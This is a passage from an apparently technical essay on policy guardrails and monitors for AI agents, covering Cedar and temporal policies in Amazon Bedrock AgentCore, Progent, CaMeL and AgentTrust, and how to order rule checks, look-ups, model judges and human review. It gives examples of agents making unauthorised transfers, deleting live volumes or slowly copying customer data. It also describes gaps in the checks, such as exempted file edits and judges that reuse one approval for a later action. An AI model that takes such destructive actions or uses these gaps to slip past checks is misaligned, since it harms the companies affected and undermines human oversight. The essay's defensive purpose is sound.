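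The policy mistakenly refuses a refund of exactly $500, which the stated rule allows. Cedar's formal analysis can find contradictions and compare two versions of a policy, but it can't find this mistake, because the policy is consistent even though it doesn't match the stated rule.

For infrastructure, a bigger limitation is the information available to the policy. AWS's *Schema constraints* lists the caller's identity and the arguments of the tool call, neither of which includes the environment a volume belongs to or the owner of a bucket. A tool could take the environment as an argument, but the agent would supply it and could get it wrong. AWS's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes custom code that runs before each call, which seems the natural place to look up these details.

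AWS's case for Cedar is that its policies are predictable and easy to analyse. The AWS post gives no figures for attacks stopped or legitimate actions blocked, so it offers nothing to compare with Progent's results.

### What somebody has to write beforehand

All three systems make quick, repeatable decisions while the agent works because a person or a model exercised judgement earlier. With Cedar, an administrator writes the policies or describes them in English for a language model to translate. In Progent, a model writes the policies from the user's request. CaMeL needs both a plan and a policy on where data may go.

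Moving the judgement earlier has advantages. Progent's model writes the first policy from only the user's request and the list of tools, so planted text can't influence that policy. A Cedar policy can be reviewed and tested before any agent depends on it. But earlier decisions are made with less information. An administrator who knows the company still can't know next week's request, and Progent's model has the request but not what the agent will later find.

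AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives examples of ambiguity in ordinary instructions. "No more than three transfers per hour" could mean three by each caller or three from each account. "After a transfer" could include one that failed. A person can ask what the rule's author meant, but software has to pick a meaning, and AWS's automatic validation confirms only that the policy is well formed and refers to tools that exist.

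Some instructions can't be turned into policies. AWS mentions a requirement to "exercise sound professional judgment", which names no action that a program could check, and custom code couldn't supply the missing definition. Another example would deny wire transfers at weekends and on bank holidays. This particular policy language can't check the day of the week, but custom code could.

Rules and judges also overlap. AgentCore policies have been able to include checks for prompt injection and sensitive data since June 2026, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026). A policy might block a form if the check is at least 20% confident that the text contains a Social Security number. The policy then applies a fixed threshold to an estimate that can be wrong.

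### Steps that are harmless one at a time

The rules so far each judge a single action. AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer's account, then invents a different account number and transfers money to it. Look-ups and transfers are both acceptable in general, so a guardrail can catch this mistake only by comparing the two actions.

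AWS's Dogwood extends Cedar with rules that can refer to earlier actions in the same session. The gateway records each request, whether it succeeded and what the tool returned. The software first checks a rule's conditions about earlier actions against this record, then passes the result to Cedar as one more fact about the current action (InfoQ, 2026).

In AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, one rule permits a transfer only to an account that an earlier look-up returned. The same pattern would suit the deletion of a volume:

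```
permit   delete_volume
when     in the last hour, get_volume returned this volume
         with environment = "staging"
```

This supplies the fact that a plain Cedar policy lacks, and takes it from the hosting company's record rather than from the agent. An agent that assumed a volume belonged to staging would have to look it up before deleting it, and a live volume would fail the check. The rule wouldn't stop the agent from looking up and deleting the wrong staging volume.

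A rule can also check authorisation by looking for an approval in the recorded history. In another of AWS's examples, a refund over $500 needs a supervisor's approval for that specific charge within the last 30 minutes. A company could require the same for publishing a file or deleting a live volume. AWS also shows how to make an approval valid for only one use. Auto mode's judge sometimes treated one approval as covering the next action, and a single-use rule can't make that mistake. However, somebody has to give the approval in a form that software can record, which people don't do when they type "go ahead" into a chat.

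Rules for sequences can either list the bad ones or state what must come before a dangerous action. AgentTrust takes the first approach, with seven detectors that cover data theft, credential harvesting, programs that install themselves permanently, privilege escalation, tampered software packages, remote control of a machine and data destruction. Such a list is bound to have gaps, since an agent with 40 tools can combine them in 64,000 three-step sequences. AWS's examples mostly take the second approach, which needs one rule for each dangerous action, however many sequences lead to it.

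A harmful sequence of actions can also look identical to a harmless one. An agent that turns off deletion protection and then deletes the database might be destroying something important or retiring an old system as instructed. Both cases involve the same steps in the same order, so telling them apart requires information from outside the action history, such as a record that the company has scheduled the system for retirement.

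A rule can catch harm that builds up gradually, such as copying the customer table a few rows at a time, by keeping a running total. For example, it could add up the rows the agent has requested and stop the agent at 5,000. AWS's *Temporal policies* warns that such a limit applies only within one session, so it works against a runaway agent but does not replace a limit in the database itself.

The history also goes back at most 24 hours, so it can't catch grants made months apart that add up to administrator privileges. The path search through the account's current settings catches those. The history is worth keeping for facts that the current state doesn't record, such as whether the agent checked a volume's label or whether a supervisor approved a refund.

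### An order of checks, and what each mistake costs

Before any check runs, a company can remove permissions the agent doesn't need and make deletions reversible. Both measures reduce the harm from later mistakes, and neither requires judging individual actions.

Surface rules should come next because they take almost no compute. They should mostly send actions to review, where a person can correct false alarms. The judge in Yang's combined system could not correct them. Look-ups, including those in the session history, come after the surface rules. A judge then receives the remaining actions with the relevant records and decides only whether anyone asked for each action. A person reviews the actions that are both doubtful and hard to reverse.

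| Check | Cost of wrongly stopping an action | Cost of wrongly letting it through |
|---|---|---|
| Surface rule | A few minutes of somebody's time | Little, if the later checks still run |
| Look-up | The agent waits until somebody corrects the record | The same mistake every time until somebody corrects the record |
| Judge | Usually one retry | The full damage, unless a person or a delay comes after it |
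| Person | The task waits or fails | The full damage, less whatever the company can undo |

A surface rule's misses are less harmful only if an action that matches no dangerous pattern goes on to the next check instead of straight to the tool. This condition is easy to break, and auto mode broke it by allowing file edits without review. Some exemptions are unavoidable, because nobody wants a language model to review every file an agent reads, but each one needs a reason why the exempt action can't do serious harm.

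Early checks can reduce the number of dangerous actions that get past the judge. Suppose 10 of an agent's 10,000 actions are dangerous, and surface rules and look-ups catch 7 of them. A judge that misses 17% of dangerous actions would then let through 0.5 on average, compared with 1.7 without those checks. With a miss rate of 81%, the figures are 2.4 and 8.1. The real gain could be larger, because the 81% came from a test in which the judge didn't have information about who owned each target, which a look-up could have supplied.

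At auto mode's published rate, the judge would still raise about 40 false alarms in those 10,000 actions. These are tolerable if the agent only has to retry, but an engineer who had to review them all could easily overlook the few dangerous actions among them. The review queue therefore has to be short, and each request should show the look-up result, such as "production database, 2 million customers", next to the command.
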